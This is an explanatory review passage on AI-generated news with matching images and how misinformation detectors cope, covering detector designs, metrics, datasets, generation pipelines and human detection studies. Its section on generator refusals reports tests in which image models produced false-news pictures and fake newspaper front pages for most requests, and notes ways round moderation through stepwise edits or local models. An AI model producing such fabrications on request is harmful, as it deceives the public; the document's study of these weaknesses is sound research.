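# AI-generated news with matching text and images, and how well misinformation detectors withstand it

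## What is multimodal fake news, and how do detectors look for it?

Multimodal fake news is false or misleading news that combines text with an image, so that the reader takes the two as one claim. Researchers mostly study it as image-text pairs, in which a picture appears with its caption, headline or article. A detector is a computer system that labels such a pair as true or false, or scores how likely it is to be true. Researchers began building detectors for image-text pairs around 2017, when people still wrote most false stories. Language models and image generators can now produce both the text and the image.

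False news often includes pictures. In *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) asked 83 raters to classify the claims behind 135,838 English-language fact-checks. In the most recent part of that sample, which ends in November 2023, about 80% of the claims depended on an image, video or sound recording.

### Three kinds of item

Imagine a town called Port Ellery, which has one road bridge.

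An *out-of-context pair* attaches a genuine photograph to a text about something else. For example, someone might post an agency photograph of a bridge that fell in another country eight years ago with the words "Port Ellery bridge collapsed this morning". The photograph is unaltered, and the caption on its own is an ordinary news sentence.

An *edited item* is genuine material that a forger has partly changed. For example, a forger might paint a crack across the central pier in a real photograph of the Port Ellery bridge, or copy the local paper's report of a road accident on the bridge and change "no injuries" to "eleven dead".

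In a *wholly generated pair*, AI creates both the text and the image without a genuine original. A language model writes a report of the bridge collapse, with quotations from an engineer who does not exist, and an image generator produces a picture of the broken bridge. The text and picture match because the forger had one made to fit the other.

Dufour and colleagues use slightly different categories. In what they call context manipulation, the claim misleads about what a picture shows, or about its date or place. One of their examples is a photograph of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore that circulated as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. Their other main category, content manipulation, covers both edited and AI-made pictures. Context manipulation was the most common type through the end of their data, and AI-made images were rare until spring 2023.

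The AI share has since become substantial. Of the 1,361 fact-checking articles that the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) counted in its July 2026 monthly report, 210 (15%) were about content made or altered with AI. This figure includes video, so it is not directly comparable with the older figures for images, and it depends on what fact-checkers choose to check. Even so, a tool that recognises only AI-made content would have found little in the other 85%.

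A detector needs both the text and the image to catch out-of-context pairs. If the same caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, a detector that reads only the caption must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong once. Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradigm Shift*, a survey of the field, state formally that no function of the text or the image alone is sufficient when the falsehood lies in the relation between them. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multimodal Fake News Detection*, give the same reason for the field's move away from single-medium detectors.

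Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, tested how well models and people detect real news photographs paired with the wrong captions. They used software to pick a convincing but wrong photograph for each genuine caption, for example one of the same politician at a different event. On a mixed set of genuine and mismatched pairs, a model that saw only the image was right 52.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The same model reached 60.2% when it also had the text. Crowd workers who were not allowed to use a search engine judged 200 pairs with 65.6% accuracy. Most of their mistakes were accepting mismatched pairs, of which they recognised only 35.0%, while they accepted 96.2% of the genuine ones.

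### Three families of detector

**Fusion classifiers** convert text and image into numbers, join the numbers and learn from labelled examples which combinations go with falsehood. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-MRD*, describe a recent one. It begins with three encoders, networks that turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers). A language encoder reads the text, an image encoder reads the picture, and a third model, CLIP, reads both. CLIP's training on 400 million image-text pairs from the web gives a picture and a fitting description similar vectors. A simple measure of mismatch, which Ai and colleagues give in their survey, is therefore

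D = 1 − sim(t, v)

where t and v are the vectors of text and image and sim is their similarity. D is near 0 when the two agree and grows as they diverge. *LLM-MRD* uses a more elaborate comparison of the same two vectors.

An attention layer then weighs the results and combines them into one vector, z, and a final layer converts z into a probability p that the item is false. In its simplest form that last step is p = σ(w·z + b), where w and b are learned numbers and σ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the learned numbers to reduce the loss

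−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

averaged over thousands of items, with y = 1 for a false item and y = 0 for a true one. A confident wrong answer costs the most. Zhou and colleagues add a teacher: a larger vision-language model writes out its reasoning about each training item, and the small detector learns to bring its own vectors close to that reasoning.

These detectors look at writing style, artefacts in the image (odd textures, inconsistent lighting) and whether the picture and text agree. They use outside facts only to the extent that the encoders or the teacher model learned them in training. Such a detector would therefore find few signs that the Port Ellery report is fake, because the report is wholly generated, soberly written and paired with a clean, matching picture.

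**Vision-language models** are general-purpose systems that take images and text together and answer in text. The user supplies an image and text and asks the model to judge them. The model converts the image into units it can process alongside the words, computes a probability for each possible answer, and returns the most likely one. Ai and colleagues distinguish three ways of using these models. A developer can leave the model as it is and rely on instructions, perhaps with a few solved examples, retrain some or all of it on labelled news, or have it work through sub-questions in steps before it answers. According to the survey, asking only for a verdict tends to produce an overall impression, which can miss a wrong number or a wrong position in the scene. Asking the model to compare the items in the picture with the text one by one works better.

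Such a model uses both the agreement between picture and text and facts retained from training. Its training data may include the location of a famous bridge but cannot include what happened this morning.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that knowledge on images alone in *WorldFact-Bench*. They took genuine pictures and altered one checkable fact in each, such as the name of an actor on a film poster, while keeping the rest plausible. Each system judged the original and the altered picture separately and scored only if it got both right, so random guessing would score 25%. On 1,000 pairs, the best of seven specialised image detectors scored 14.2%, and the best general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 32.2%. Two of the detectors scored zero, one because it called every picture real and the other because it called every picture fake. Gemini accepted 95% of the originals but caught only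 36% of the alterations, a bias towards "real" that the crowd workers also showed.

**Retrieval systems** look for outside evidence before they judge. Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021), in a paper on checking captioned news photographs against the web, set out the procedure in a form that later systems still resemble:

1. A reverse image search finds other web pages that carry the photograph. The system collects captions and titles from up to 20 of them, along with the names of people, places and things that the search service associates with the picture.
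2. A search with the caption as the query returns up to ten other images.
3. The system compares the caption with the text it found, the photograph with the images it found, and the photograph with the caption.
4. A classifier joins the three comparisons and outputs the probability that the pair is false.

Many search results have nothing to do with the claim, so the third step needs a way to ignore them. The system gives each piece of evidence j a weight

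p_j = exp(q·m_j) / Σ_k exp(q·m_k)

where q is the vector of the claim and m_j that of the evidence. Evidence close to the claim gets most of the weight. When the researchers removed either the retrieved images or the retrieved captions, performance fell markedly.

For the old photograph passed off as Port Ellery, the first step will probably be enough, because the captions from eight years ago name another country. For the wholly generated pair, the image search may return nothing useful, and a lack of matches proves little about a local event, so the system has to look for other evidence. *DEFAME* (2024) lets a model choose among reverse image search, web search, image search and an estimate of where the picture was taken.

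Detectors in this family differ from the others by checking a story against outside facts, so their verdicts depend on what the search finds. A forger can plant false documents for the search to find (evidence contamination). Even with the right page, a detector can still reach the wrong verdict if it fails to recognise that the page concerns the same person, place and date. In tests by Chen and colleagues, retrieval raised the score of Kimi-K2.6 from 12.9% to 26.9%, but that of the smaller InternVL3.5-8B only from 8.9% to 10.1%.

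### Whether AI made it, and whether it is true

Origin detection asks whether content came from a generative model. Truth is a separate matter, and *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2026) accordingly sorts news along two axes. With Port Ellery filled in, the four combinations look like this:

| | Human-made | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A reporter's story about the bridge closing for repairs, with the reporter's own photograph | The council's notice of the same closure, drafted by a language model and openly illustrated with a generated drawing |
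| **False** | The foreign photograph under the words "Port Ellery bridge collapsed this morning" | The generated report and picture of a collapse that never happened |

Origin detection separates the columns. A reader who wants to know whether to avoid the bridge needs the rows.

*MERIT* (2025) lists several ways to test a picture's origin: noise and compression statistics, traces left by particular generators, classifiers trained on synthetic images, and provenance methods such as watermarks and C2PA, a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. It treats a picture's authenticity and its fit with the text as related but distinct problems, and uses a separate module for each. In one common case, origin does count as evidence. If a supposed photograph of the bridge collapse came from an image generator, it cannot document the collapse, though the bridge may still have fallen.

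A detector can end up detecting whether a story was machine-written instead of whether it is false, without anyone noticing. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) showed this for text-only celebrity news in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*. They had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories and write false ones, then trained detectors on different mixtures of human and machine text. In one mixture, every true story was a machine paraphrase and every false story was written by a person. A detector trained on it, using the language model RoBERTa, caught only 4.4% of machine-written false stories, apparently because it had learned to classify machine text as true. When ChatGPT wrote a third of the false training stories, that figure rose to 98.0%.

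Detectors can also misjudge true stories. When all the true training stories were human-written and some of the false ones came from ChatGPT, accuracy on machine-paraphrased true stories dropped abruptly. Training only on human-written stories, true and false, gave fairly balanced results on all four types. The ChatGPT text dates from 2023, but newer generators do not remove the shortcut of treating machine-written text as false, because it comes from training data in which machine-written stories are always false. A high score on generated fakes therefore means little unless the detector has also been tested on generated true stories.

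### How researchers score a detector

Suppose 1,000 items pass through a detector, and 200 of them are false.

| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False items** | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| **True items** | 40 | 760 | 800 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are in fact false, here 140 out of 180, or 78%. *Recall* is the share of false items that the detector flags, here 140 out of 200, or 70%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 74%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

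*Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 90% in this example, but a detector that passed every item as true would score 80% and catch nothing. Zhou and colleagues' results also show that accuracy can overstate how well a detector catches false items. On their test portion of GossipCop, a set of celebrity stories where about 19% of the items are false, their detector had an accuracy of 90.2% but an F1 on the false items of 71.9%. On Weibo21, a Chinese set with nearly equal numbers of true and false items, the figures were 95.9% and 95.7%.

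All these numbers depend on a threshold, the score at which the detector starts to flag items, but *ROC-AUC* does not. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The table above gives one point on it, 70% recall at a false-alarm rate of 5% (40 out of 800). The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that the detector rates a random true item as more likely to be true than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two true items score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false items score 0.6 and 0.2, the true item scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, and the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

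Precision also depends heavily on the share of false items in the test. If only 20 of the 1,000 items were false, the same detector at the same threshold would catch 14 of them and wrongly flag 49 true ones. Recall and ROC-AUC would stay the same, but precision would fall from 78% to 22%. Results from test sets that are half true and half false are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a newsroom or platform would face.

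### The datasets that recur

*MDFEND* (Nan, Cao and colleagues, 2021) introduced **Weibo21**, a dataset of 4,488 false and 4,640 true posts from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, with their pictures and comments. The posts date from December 2014 to March 2021 and cover nine subject areas, from science to entertainment. Weibo's moderators had judged the false posts to be misinformation, and a verification service had confirmed the true ones.

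**GossipCop** is the celebrity half of *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018), with 5,323 false and 16,817 true stories in the original release. The false ones are stories that the fact-checking site GossipCop rated below 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. That site mostly covered false stories, so the researchers took all the true ones from a single outlet, E! Online. A detector can therefore do well by recognising E! Online's house style. It can also check whether a story has a picture, since nearly all the true stories had one, against 31% of the false ones. Keeping only items with pictures removes the second shortcut but not the first.

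**NewsCLIPpings**, a dataset by Luo and colleagues, takes its photographs and captions from The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post. The balanced subset has 71,072 pairs for training, 7,024 for validation and 7,264 for testing, half of them mismatched. Every caption appears once with the right picture and once with a wrong one, so a detector cannot identify the mismatches from the text alone. However, software created the mismatches, so they lack the purpose of a real hoax. Later studies often combine the dataset with web evidence that Abdelnabi and colleagues gathered, as *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) did.

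All three sets predate the current image generators, and none was designed around wholly generated pairs, which newer collections such as MiRAGeNews supply.

### When the news changes, and when the forger adapts

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it later meets. It can happen without anyone trying to fool the detector. Nan and colleagues illustrate it with vocabulary: military news often uses "navy" and "army", while education news uses "students" and "teacher". Word patterns that help identify false stories in one area may not help in the other. Adding training data from other areas usually improves a detector, but not always. When the researchers trained a simple text classifier on all nine areas of Weibo21 together, its overall F1 rose, but its F1 on health news was 87.7%, down from 90.5% when it was trained on health data alone.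 A new publisher, a later year or a new generator can also cause a shift.

A forger may cause one on purpose. A *one-off forger* makes an item, posts it and moves on, without regard to any particular detector. An *adaptive attacker* changes the item in response to the detector's output. If the detector flags the Port Ellery report, the attacker rewords it, perhaps swaps the picture, and resubmits it until it passes.

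How efficiently an attacker can fool a detector depends on what the attacker can see. With access to the detector's internals (a *white-box* attack), the attacker can calculate which small changes to the input would move the score fastest. Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) uses the same kind of information to improve a generator against a detector. An attacker who sees only the verdicts (a *black-box* attack) must use trial and error, which takes more attempts, and a platform can limit those. A numerical score helps this attacker more than a plain "true" or "false", because the attacker can tell whether a failed attempt came closer. Many research detectors come with public code, so anyone who deploys one unchanged should assume a white-box attacker.

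The items in a standard test set do not change in response to the detector. A score on Weibo21 or GossipCop therefore measures how well a detector catches fake news from a particular period, made by forgers who do not revise their work to evade it.

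## How do generative models make a false story with a matching picture?

To make a false story with a matching picture, a forger needs a model that can write news and one that can draw what the story describes. News-writing models became available in 2019, usable image generators opened to the public in 2022, and by 2026 a single chatbot could do both in one conversation.

### From generated articles to generated pairs

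Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a language model that writes complete news articles. Other language models of the time simply continued whatever text they received, which gave the user little control. Grover treats an article as five fields and learns their joint probability

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

where the domain is the outlet's web address. The user fills in some fields and Grover writes the rest, word by word. Given an outlet, a date and a headline, it produces a body in roughly that outlet's style. It can then invent an author and replace the headline with one that suits the finished article better. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 120 gigabytes of news.

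Crowd workers rated 100 articles of each of four kinds: genuine news, news written by Grover, human-written propaganda and Grover's rewrites of that propaganda. Grover's news scored below genuine news, but its rewrites of propaganda scored 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the ratings reflect its style more than whether they believed it.

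Zellers and colleagues also tested how well classifiers could distinguish Grover's articles from human-written news. After training on 5,000 Grover articles, the best existing model reached 73% accuracy, and a classifier built from Grover itself reached 92%. These tests used only text and measured whether classifiers could identify machine-written articles, not false ones.

Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020), in *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News*, paired machine-written articles with real photographs. For their dataset, NeuralNews, they took New York Times articles from 2010 to 2018, had Grover write new versions from the original headlines and text, and kept the original photographs. They left out GAN images because earlier research had shown that classifiers easily spot these, even from generators they weren't trained on, so real photographs made the fakes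 harder to detect at the time.

NeuralNews contains about 128,000 articles in four equal groups. The table shows the share of crowd workers who correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written the article. Some judged without preparation, and others first saw examples that pointed out mismatches between text and picture.

| Article | Caption | Unprepared readers | Prepared readers |
|---|---|---|---|
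| Real | Real | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| Real | Generated | 34.0% | 78.7% |
| Generated | Real | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| Generated | Generated | 44.0% | 55.3% |

Unprepared readers took most of the generated articles for human work, and preparation raised their accuracy only slightly above chance. The jump for real articles with generated captions is partly due to the scoring, since the researchers accepted any of four answers that pointed to an inconsistency. A separate group, which saw articles without pictures, recognised 68.8% of the generated ones. This group had also received a hint to look for contradictions between headline and text, so it is unclear whether the lack of pictures made the fakes easier to recognise.

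DIDAN, the detector that Tan and colleagues proposed, looks for disagreement between an article and its picture and caption. In one of their examples, the article names one British prime minister and the caption another. They trained DIDAN partly on genuine articles with the wrong pictures attached, to teach it to recognize mismatches. At the time, forgers could use Grover to write any story they wanted but had to take the photograph from an archive, and the approach relies on that limit.

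Diffusion models removed that limit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators up to October 2026, date the method in its current form to 2020 and identify it as the basis of most generators today. Training starts with a real picture x₀ and mixes random noise ε into it:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

As the step number t rises, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the picture becomes noise. A network learns to estimate the noise ε from the noisy picture x_t, the step number and a vector c that encodes a written description of the picture. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time. Each estimate depends on c, so the description influences the picture at every step.

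The popular image generators Midjourney and DALL-E opened to the public in July 2022. According to EDMO's *Generative AI marks the beginning of a new era for disinformation*, they first became central to widely noticed disinformation some months later, in the same weeks that ChatGPT and GPT-4 dominated public discussion. Wu and colleagues list the best-known fakes of 2023, including images of Donald Trump being arrested and Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. The timing fits the fact-check data of Dufour and colleagues, in which AI-made images were rare until spring 2023.

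Developers now build image generation into general-purpose chatbots. Google's Nano Banana Pro, for example, is the image model of Gemini 3 Pro. A user can ask the chatbot for a story and a matching picture, then ask for corrections to either. Some of these systems also make a plan or search the web before generating the picture.

### The stages of a pipeline

Researchers need large numbers of generated fakes to test detectors, and they use similar methods to make them. They start from a real report, change its facts, have a model generate a picture from the changed text, and discard the failures. Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues (2023) documented the text stages in detail in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, using GPT-3.5. Their collection contains only text, but later ones such as MiRAGeNews include pictures.

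A real report gives the false story plausible names, places and structure. It also gives researchers a reliable label, because they can compare the altered story with the original. Lucas and colleagues drew on 7,626 true articles and social media posts, many about Covid-19 or US politics. Suppose the Port Ellery newspaper reports that the town's bridge will close for two nights while a crew resurfaces the road.

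The language model then changes the facts. Lucas and colleagues asked for three degrees of change, from subtle to blatant. Applied to the bridge, they might look like this:

| Degree of change | Altered story |
|---|---|
| Minor | The bridge will close for two weeks while a crew resurfaces the road. |
| Major | The bridge will close until spring because engineers have found a crack in the central pier. |
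| Critical | The bridge has collapsed. |

In one example from the study, a minor change turned "twice as many" into "five times". The researchers also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the true stories without changing their facts, which helps prevent detectors from simply treating all machine-written text as false.

To make the picture, a model condenses the altered story into a description of a scene, and an image generator draws it. The story about the crack might become a view from the riverbank, with barriers across the approach road and a dark line running down the central pier. The generator probably wasn't trained on pictures of this bridge, so it will draw a generic one unless the forger supplies a photograph.

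GPT-3.5 produced 43,272 texts, but Lucas and colleagues kept only 27,667 (64%) after checking each one against its source. First, three language models voted on whether the text followed from the source or contradicted it. This removed 3,617 texts whose logic did not fit their label. A second tool then scored factual agreement with the source from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept false stories that scored up to 0.36 and true ones that scored at least 0.61. This removed 3,281 supposedly false stories that stayed too close to the facts and 8,707 supposedly true ones that strayed from them. The model was from 2023, and current ones would probably have fewer texts removed.

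A filter of this kind is also likely to remove some of the subtlest fakes, because a false story that differs from its source in one small detail will tend to score high for factual agreement. Detectors may then do better on the collection than they would against a careful forger.

With pictures, the filter would also reject a bridge with a misspelled road sign or a crack in the wrong pier. How well this works depends on how many attempts the forger can afford. If each attempt has a chance q of passing inspection, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

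1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a usable picture, ten attempts give an 89% chance of getting at least one. Wu and colleagues point out that cheap, fast generators make this trial and error more practical. A forger can also filter the results with a detector and keep only those it classifies as genuine, which is the simplest form of adaptive attack.

### Why the picture agrees with the text

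The order of these stages explains why generated pairs are hard to detect. In an out-of-context pair, the photograph existed before the false caption. The forger picks the closest available photograph, but it still shows another event, and details such as the wrong season or a foreign road sign may reveal the mismatch. In a generated pair, the false text comes first, and the generator makes the picture from it. The picture is a sample from p(x | c), the distribution of pictures x that fit the description c.

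Many diffusion models strengthen this agreement on purpose. At each step they estimate the noise twice, once with the description and once without it, and exaggerate the difference:

ε̂ = ε(x_t) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)]

When w is greater than 1, the description influences the picture more than it would through training alone, so the picture tends to illustrate the text literally.

A detector that relies on the mismatch D = 1 − sim(t, v) will therefore give the fake a low score. It may even score the fake lower than real news, because real news photographs are often only loosely connected to their stories. Tan and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions the British prime minister and shows the British flag. In their study, readers disagreed widely about how well pictures and text belonged together. The false pairs in NewsCLIPpings are mismatched, so a detector trained only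 on that dataset could rate the flag as more suspicious than the generated picture of the cracked pier.

The agreement between picture and text has limits. Much of what a news story claims cannot be checked against a picture, which can show a crack but not that engineers found it on Monday. Generators also make mistakes, and Wu and colleagues caution that only task-specific tests can establish how reliably a given model keeps a scene consistent with its caption. A picture that matches the text may also differ from the real place. Someone who lives in Port Ellery may notice that the bridge in the picture has an extra pier. A detector could find the same error, but it would need a photograph of the real bridge or some other outside evidence. Without that, it can use only traces of the generation process in the image and the style of the writing.

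### What the 2026 image models added

The most important addition is legible text. Earlier generators usually garbled lettering, so they were limited to scenes. The developers of ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image 3.0 say the models can produce lettering in several languages and whole pages laid out like documents. Wu and colleagues observe that a model that can do this for a poster can do it for a counterfeit notice, a receipt or a screenshot. They add that accuracy still varies with the script, font size and layout. Their account relies largely on the developers' own documentation, so it shows which kinds of forgery are feasible but not how often they succeed.

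Such forgeries are already circulating. In October 2026, a generated cover of the French satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo spread online, showing protesters chanting "free Palestine" alongside "free iPhone" and "free Balenciaga". Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Charlie Hebdo Cover On French Protests* (2026) established that the magazine had never published it. The technology site Notebookcheck describes a fake report that circulated in late July 2026, imitating the German television news programme Tagesschau and alleging a Russian link to an attack on a parade in Berlin. The report was apparently made with ChatGPT.

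A false front page puts the headline, article, photograph and caption in one image file, and the accompanying post may say no more than "look at this". A detector that reads only the post will miss the claim, and one that compares the post with the picture will find that they agree. The forgery also gains credibility from a real newspaper's name. However, anyone with access to an archive can easily check a dated front page. *Klingbeil und Epstein* (Wannenmacher, 2026), a fact-check for the Austrian site Mimikama, compared a generated Wall Street Journal page dated 26 January 2026 with the real one, which had a large photograph of a snow-covered street in Nashville.

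Other new features help with the picture itself. Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent across pictures, so a forger could show the same invented engineer at the bridge, at a press conference and in a hospital corridor. Readers often take several matching pictures as confirmation of an event, but Wu and colleagues warn that pictures made from the same references corroborate one another only weakly. Models that search the web can add a real street sign or company logo to a picture of an event that never happened, which makes a generic-looking bridge less of an obstacle. With conversational editing, the forger can fix the extra pier without redrawing the rest of the picture.

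### How often generators refuse

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can make it refuse requests for false news. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, has repeatedly tested whether generators refuse. *Il nuovo generatore di immagini di Grok può essere un diffusore* (Brewster and Rubinson, 2024) reports an early NewsGuard test in which the generator available through the chatbot Grok was at least 35% more likely than DALL-E or Midjourney to produce a misleading picture on request. In December 2025, NewsGuard asked Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims, on subjects from public health to Russian influence operations, and it produced a picture for every one. *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (NewsGuard, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's generator complied in 80% of cases when the claims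 concerned candidates in the US midterm elections.

The latest test, published on 4 December 2026 as NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, concerned front pages. Wannenmacher reports that the testers entered 18 debunked claims in two languages each, asked ChatGPT Images 2.6 for a realistic newspaper page every time, and got one for 33 of the 36 requests (92%). The testers had not named a newspaper, but ChatGPT put a false story about the German politician Lars Klingbeil under the name of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in one image and of the Wall Street Journal in another. A single request produced the German page's text, a "photograph" of two men in front of a striped building, and a caption that placed them at the scene of the story.

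ChatGPT added a warning against sharing the Wall Street Journal page as a real report, but the warning appeared below the image, so it is lost when someone saves or crops the image.

The sample of 36 requests is small. If the requests were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate would run from about 78% to 97%, and it should be wider because each claim appears twice. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, as it sells safety services and data on false claims to AI companies. *KI-Test* (Niederhäuser, 2026), an investigation by the newsroom CORRECTIV.Schweiz, supports NewsGuard's findings. It reported that chatbots made it very easy to fake posts by real Swiss news outlets and that the most widely used provider had the most serious gaps.

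According to Notebookcheck, CORRECTIV cautions that its test is not an overall verdict on the models, since other wordings or outlets can produce different results. The companies' ranking can also change with the task. In one NewsGuard audit of how often chatbots repeat false claims, Gemini at times did worse than ChatGPT.

All these tests may understate how easily a new falsehood gets past a model's safeguards. NewsGuard used claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, which a company could in principle list and block. Such a list would not include a newly invented story like the crack in the Port Ellery bridge. A forger can also approach the goal through a series of small edits, each harmless on its own, so Wu and colleagues recommend that safety tests cover whole sequences of requests.

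Refusals matter least when forgers run the model on their own computers. Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen-Image 2.1, which accepts up to ten reference images and can edit selected parts of a picture. A forger who runs it locally avoids a hosting service's moderation and is limited only by the licence, the law and the cost of the hardware.

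## How well do people and detectors recognise generated news?

Someone who sees the generated report of the Port Ellery bridge collapse might notice that a machine made it, or that it is false. Most studies of generated news test the ability to tell that a machine made an item, which is easier to measure because the researchers know which items they generated. The best models of 2026 recognise machine-written prose and AI-made portraits better than people do. They do less well at recognising counterfeit documents and deciding whether a pictured event happened.

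### What people notice

In *MiRAGeNews*, Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) built an early collection of news pairs in which both the image and the caption were generated. They took 6,500 captioned photographs from the New York Times and had GPT-4 rewrite the captions to be misleading but keep the original names. They then used Midjourney 5.2 to generate a picture for each new caption, choosing it for its realistic pictures and fairly lenient moderation. The collection has 12,500 pairs for training and validation and 2,500 for testing.

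The researchers also asked 112 students on a graduate course in language processing to judge 20 pairs each, deciding separately whether the image and the caption were generated. Three students judged each pair. By majority vote, they recognised 60.3% of the generated images and 53.5% of the generated captions.

In results for whole pairs, given in an appendix, the students recognised 97% of the genuine pairs but only 45.8% of the generated ones. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the other results, because a pair counted as caught if a student suspected either half, so the rate for pairs should be at least as high as the rate for images. Huang and colleagues compare the students' performance to random guessing, but guessers would have flagged genuine and generated pairs equally often, whereas the students flagged 3% of the genuine pairs and 45.8% of the generated ones. Like the crowd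 workers who judged NewsCLIPpings, the students mostly erred by accepting pairs they should have rejected. They also agreed only weakly with each other.

When students correctly identified a generated picture, they most often cited texture (24.2%) and the shapes of objects (18.2%) as clues. For captions, they most often cited biased language (28.2%) and unlikely actions (27.3%). A neutrally worded caption about a plausible event, such as a bridge closure, has neither of these caption clues.

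*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) tested text alone. In 2,318 judgments, 1,054 people rated short news texts on two scales, from machine-written to human-written and from fake to legitimate. Six language models, the newest of them GPT-4o, wrote the machine texts. Participants rated human and machine texts about equally likely to be human-written, and no model's texts were notably easier to recognise than the others'.

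However, about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments followed that proportion, only about 46 were of human-written texts, which is enough to rule out a large difference but not a modest one. The study also measured fatigue. People improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 they became less accurate and called more texts fake.

People do better with portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, analysed answers from 1,667 adults who had judged real photographs and AI versions of the same faces. Average accuracy was 85%, with 88.5% among people in their twenties and 65.9% among those in their sixties. The participants were volunteers who had found the test online, and the AI portraits date from July 2025. A single face in close-up is also a simpler subject than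 a news scene.

### How detectors did on MiRAGeNews

The detector that Huang and colleagues trained, MiRAGe, scores the picture and the caption separately and then combines the scores.

The detector uses two models to score the picture. One converts the whole image into a vector and scores that. The other checks objects separately, because generators often make local mistakes such as merged fingers or bent buildings. It cuts out each object and sends it to one of 300 classifiers, each trained on only one kind of object. For each kind, the detector keeps the highest score, or records 0 if the picture has no such object. A final layer combines these 300 numbers with the score for the whole image into one image score, z_img.

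The caption goes through a similar process. One model scores its vector, and another rates it on 18 concepts that a language model found useful for telling the captions apart. Together they give a text score, z_txt. The probability that the pair is generated is then

p = σ((z_img + z_txt) / 2)

If the picture of the broken bridge scores 3 and its sober caption scores −1, the average is 1 and p is about 0.73.

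This formula adds up the evidence from the text and the image but never compares the two, so it cannot reliably detect out-of-context pairs. If someone swaps the photographs in two genuine pairs, the same four scores go into the original pairs and the swapped ones, so both sets have the same total. No threshold can therefore have both original pairs below it and both swapped pairs above it.

The researchers tested the detectors on unfamiliar material, using captions from the BBC and CNN and pictures from two other generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. The table shows the results from 2024. They retrained HAMMER, an earlier detector for manipulated image-text pairs, on their own data.

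| Detector | Generated items caught, familiar sources | Genuine items accepted, familiar sources | Generated items caught, new sources | Genuine items accepted, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image only | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.4% | 96.9% |
| MiRAGe, image only | 97.2% | 98.8% | 71.3% | 82.8% |
| MiRAGe, text only | 76.0% | 90.4% | 91.6% | 59.4% |
| MiRAGe, combined | 98.4% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 76.4% |
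| HAMMER, retrained | 99.2% | 99.6% | 70.8% | 93.8% |

GPT-4o had no training on this collection, so "familiar" in its case only means that the sources are the New York Times and Midjourney. It missed nearly all the Midjourney pictures but caught 88.4% and 96.0% of the DALL-E 3 pictures in the two sets that contained them. GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 both come from OpenAI, and Huang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's training data included DALL-E images. When the captions were added, GPT-4o caught fewer of the DALL-E 3 pairs, 80.2% and 85.5%.

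MiRAGe's image detector caught about a quarter fewer of the generated images when they came from the new generators. The combined detector still caught 91.0% of the generated pairs, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Much of this false flagging came from the text detector, which was trained on genuine captions from the New York Times and flagged about 41% of the genuine BBC and CNN captions as generated. If 2% of the pairs on a platform were generated, the combined detector would raise nearly 13 false alarms for every generated pair it caught. The retrained HAMMER raised fewer false alarms but missed more generated pairs, and its overall accuracy was almost the same (82.3%, against 83.7% for the combined detector).

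These scores also cannot show whether a detector recognises false news or only generated news, because every false pair in MiRAGeNews is generated and every true pair is human-made. A detector that recognised only origin could score perfectly, because the test set contains no accurate generated items for it to wrongly reject and no false human-made ones for it to wrongly accept.

### The bias against machine-written text

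In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of error on text alone. They had ChatGPT write false articles from the titles and descriptions of false celebrity stories in GossipCop. They then trained ten detectors (five language models in two sizes each) on human-written true stories and on false stories from both people and ChatGPT.

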